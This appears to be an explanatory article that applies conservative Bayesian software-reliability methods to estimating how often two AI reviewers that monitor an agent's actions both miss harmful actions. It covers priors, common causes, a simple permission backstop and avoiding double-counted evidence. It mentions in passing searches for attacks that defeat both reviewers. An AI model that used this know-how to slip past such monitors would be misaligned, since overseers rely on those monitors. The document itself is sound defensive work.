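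Zhao and colleagues also consider a vehicle that changes after testing, as AI reviewers often do. Suppose that version 1 has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that version 2 is no worse, version 2 needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80% it needs 170 million, which is more than version 1 needed. Version 2 can need more because the assessor had a direct belief about the safety of version 1 but knows version 2 only by comparison.

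A very long clean record for version 1 can even make it harder to argue for version 2, because the small doubt that version 2 is worse matters more if version 1 is almost perfect. A company that replaces a reviewer therefore needs some direct evidence about the new pair, as well as an argument that the new model is an improvement.

### Conservative for one question only

A prior that is conservative for one question can be optimistic for another. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for the expected failure rate differs from the worst prior for confidence in an upper bound. An analyst who uses either prior to answer the other question will get a result that is too favourable. For example, the table of doubts gives cautious expected rates, but its worst-case priors assign no probability to joint failure rates above z, so analysts should not use them to calculate the chance of a much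 higher rate.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measure how much more evidence an assessor needs after specifying only part of a prior. With a uniform prior, 4,602 successful runs justify a 99% probability that software will also survive its next 46 runs. Suppose the assessor keeps only three probabilities from that prior, namely that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, or above 1 in 10,000. Under the worst prior consistent with those probabilities, 46,861 successful runs are needed. The tenfold difference comes entirely from details of the uniform prior that the assessor may never have meant to assert.

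If the assessor's beliefs divide the possible failure rates into only two ranges, a single observed failure reduces the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, no matter how many successes were also observed. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect. If a company's reviewers had one joint miss, a statement such as "q is probably below 0.1" would not be enough on its own.

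Logs that lack detail can also lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they are used conservatively. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds this for logs that record a safety monitor's errors without separating missed dangers from false alarms. For A and B, the log should show which reviewer failed, on which action and in what way.

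### A backup that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying probabilities is justified without assuming that failures are independent. It involves a complex system, A, that sometimes fails, and a system, B, that is so simple it may have no dangerous faults. The idea arose from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which has a protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired backup.

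The argument has three steps:

1. Both systems can fail on the same input only if A fails and B has a fault.
2. In the worst case, a faulty B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B has a fault does not depend on which input arrives next. If the two probabilities are known, learning that B is faulty does not change the chance that A will fail on that input.

The joint failure rate is therefore at most A's failure rate multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. Hard inputs make ordinary systems fail together, but they don't affect this bound, because it depends on whether B has any fault, not on how often B fails.

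An assessor's beliefs about the two probabilities may still be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both systems. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate probability C for such common causes:

joint failure rate ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

With C at 1 in 100,000, A's failure rate at 1 in 1,000 and a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is 20 per million. If the assessor could reduce each of the last two probabilities to 1 in 10,000, their product would be only 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be above 10 per million because of C.

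An Airbus A340 flight in 2005 shows why C should have its own term. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfers could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but another computer discarded its warnings unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the accident to a mistaken idea of how to judge whether the fuel-control computers were healthy, which affected both the control and warning systems.

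*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) extends the analysis of a possibly perfect system. One result does not assume that the assessor's beliefs are independent. An assessor who is 95% confident that A's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that the probability of a fault in B is below 1 in 10,000, can be at least 85% confident that the joint failure rate is below 1 in 100 million. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts".

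No current language model could plausibly be perfect, and Yang's rule layer is not perfect either, because it missed 75 of 560 actions. A better candidate is a simple permission system that prevents an AI agent from deleting a company's production data. Engineers might be able to prove that such a system has no dangerous faults, but it would protect against only that kind of harm.

### Does the posterior only repeat the prior?

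With no joint failures, the data count strongly against high values of q but barely distinguish between low ones, so for low values all these methods mostly reflect what the analyst believed beforehand. If q were 0.5, B would catch all ten of A's misses only about once in 1,000 tests. B would catch all ten 99% of the time if q were 0.001 and 90% of the time if q were 0.01, so the result changes the odds between these two values by a factor of only 1.1. CBI has the same limitation. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge in their 2025 paper that claims of extremely high reliability will need partial priors with a strong influence on the result.

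One response is to report the answers from several defensible priors and check whether the decision changes. If the company would pay for B as long as it stopped at least half of A's misses, all four priors in the first table support the purchase. If the company needed q to be below 0.05, only the near-independence prior would support it. The analyst can then calculate how much evidence would bring the mean of q below 0.05 under the other priors. With the rule-layer prior, it would take about 100 misses by A, all caught by B. With the two-model prior, it would take about 540. At A's miss rate, it would take about 100,000 and 540,000 harmful actions, respectively, to produce that many misses.

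Analysts can also test a prior by calculating how likely it made the observed data, which is called a prior predictive check. The two-model prior fails because it gave only a 0.2% chance that B would catch all ten. Either A and B share fewer weaknesses than Haiku and Opus, or the test omitted actions that would have defeated both. The near-independence prior passes because it gave this result a 91% chance, but any prior concentrated near zero would also pass. With only ten misses, the check can detect a prior that is too pessimistic but not one that is moderately too optimistic.

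A single prior for q also hides that different common causes leave different evidence. Suppose A and B use the same provider, and the company lets an action through when neither gives a verdict. The company can estimate each cause separately and add the estimates, as long as each joint failure is counted under only one cause.

| Cause of joint misses | Evidence | Joint misses per million harmful actions |
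|---|---|---|
| Hard cases, 0.1% of harmful actions | Both reviewers missed 8 of 1,000 in a stress campaign | 9 |
| Outages at the shared provider | Neither reviewer answered 20 of the last million requests | 20 |
| Ordinary actions | B caught all ten that A missed | 9 to 420, depending on the prior |

The estimate for hard cases starts from a uniform prior, but that prior has little influence after eight observed joint misses. Nearly all the dependence on prior beliefs is in the last row, so more stress tests on the same hard cases would do little to reduce the uncertainty in the total.

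### Combining evidence without counting it twice

Results from the other remedies can enter a Bayesian estimate through the prior or the likelihood. Direct observations of A and B, including the ten misses and the stress campaign results, belong in the likelihood, but the analyst must first weight the campaign results to match deployment. Failure counts from other systems belong in the prior, usually with reduced weight. A proven limit on the joint failure rate restricts the values that the prior allows. A perturbation search that finds attacks on both reviewers can help estimate how often attackers would succeed, but the analyst needs a separate prior for how often they attack.

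Each observation must be counted only once. If an analyst used the ten misses to update a uniform prior and then counted them again as new data, the estimate of q would fall from 0.083 to 0.045 without any new information.

It is also easy to double count data in less obvious ways. In the near-failure example, extrapolation put q between 0.015 and 0.13, with a central estimate of 0.054. A Beta(3, 53) prior roughly represents that result. If B then caught ten new misses by A, the mean would fall to 0.045. But the analyst could not use the original ten misses for this update, because the extrapolation had already used A's highest risk scores, which would normally include those misses. The analyst could instead collect a new sample or fit one model to all the scores and failures together.

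Borrowed evidence can also overlap, since the same incident may appear in a public database, in a hierarchical model based on that database and in the memory of an expert who supplies a prior. Experts should therefore state their beliefs before they see the company's test results, and list the incidents those beliefs are based on so that the analyst can remove them from the other data.
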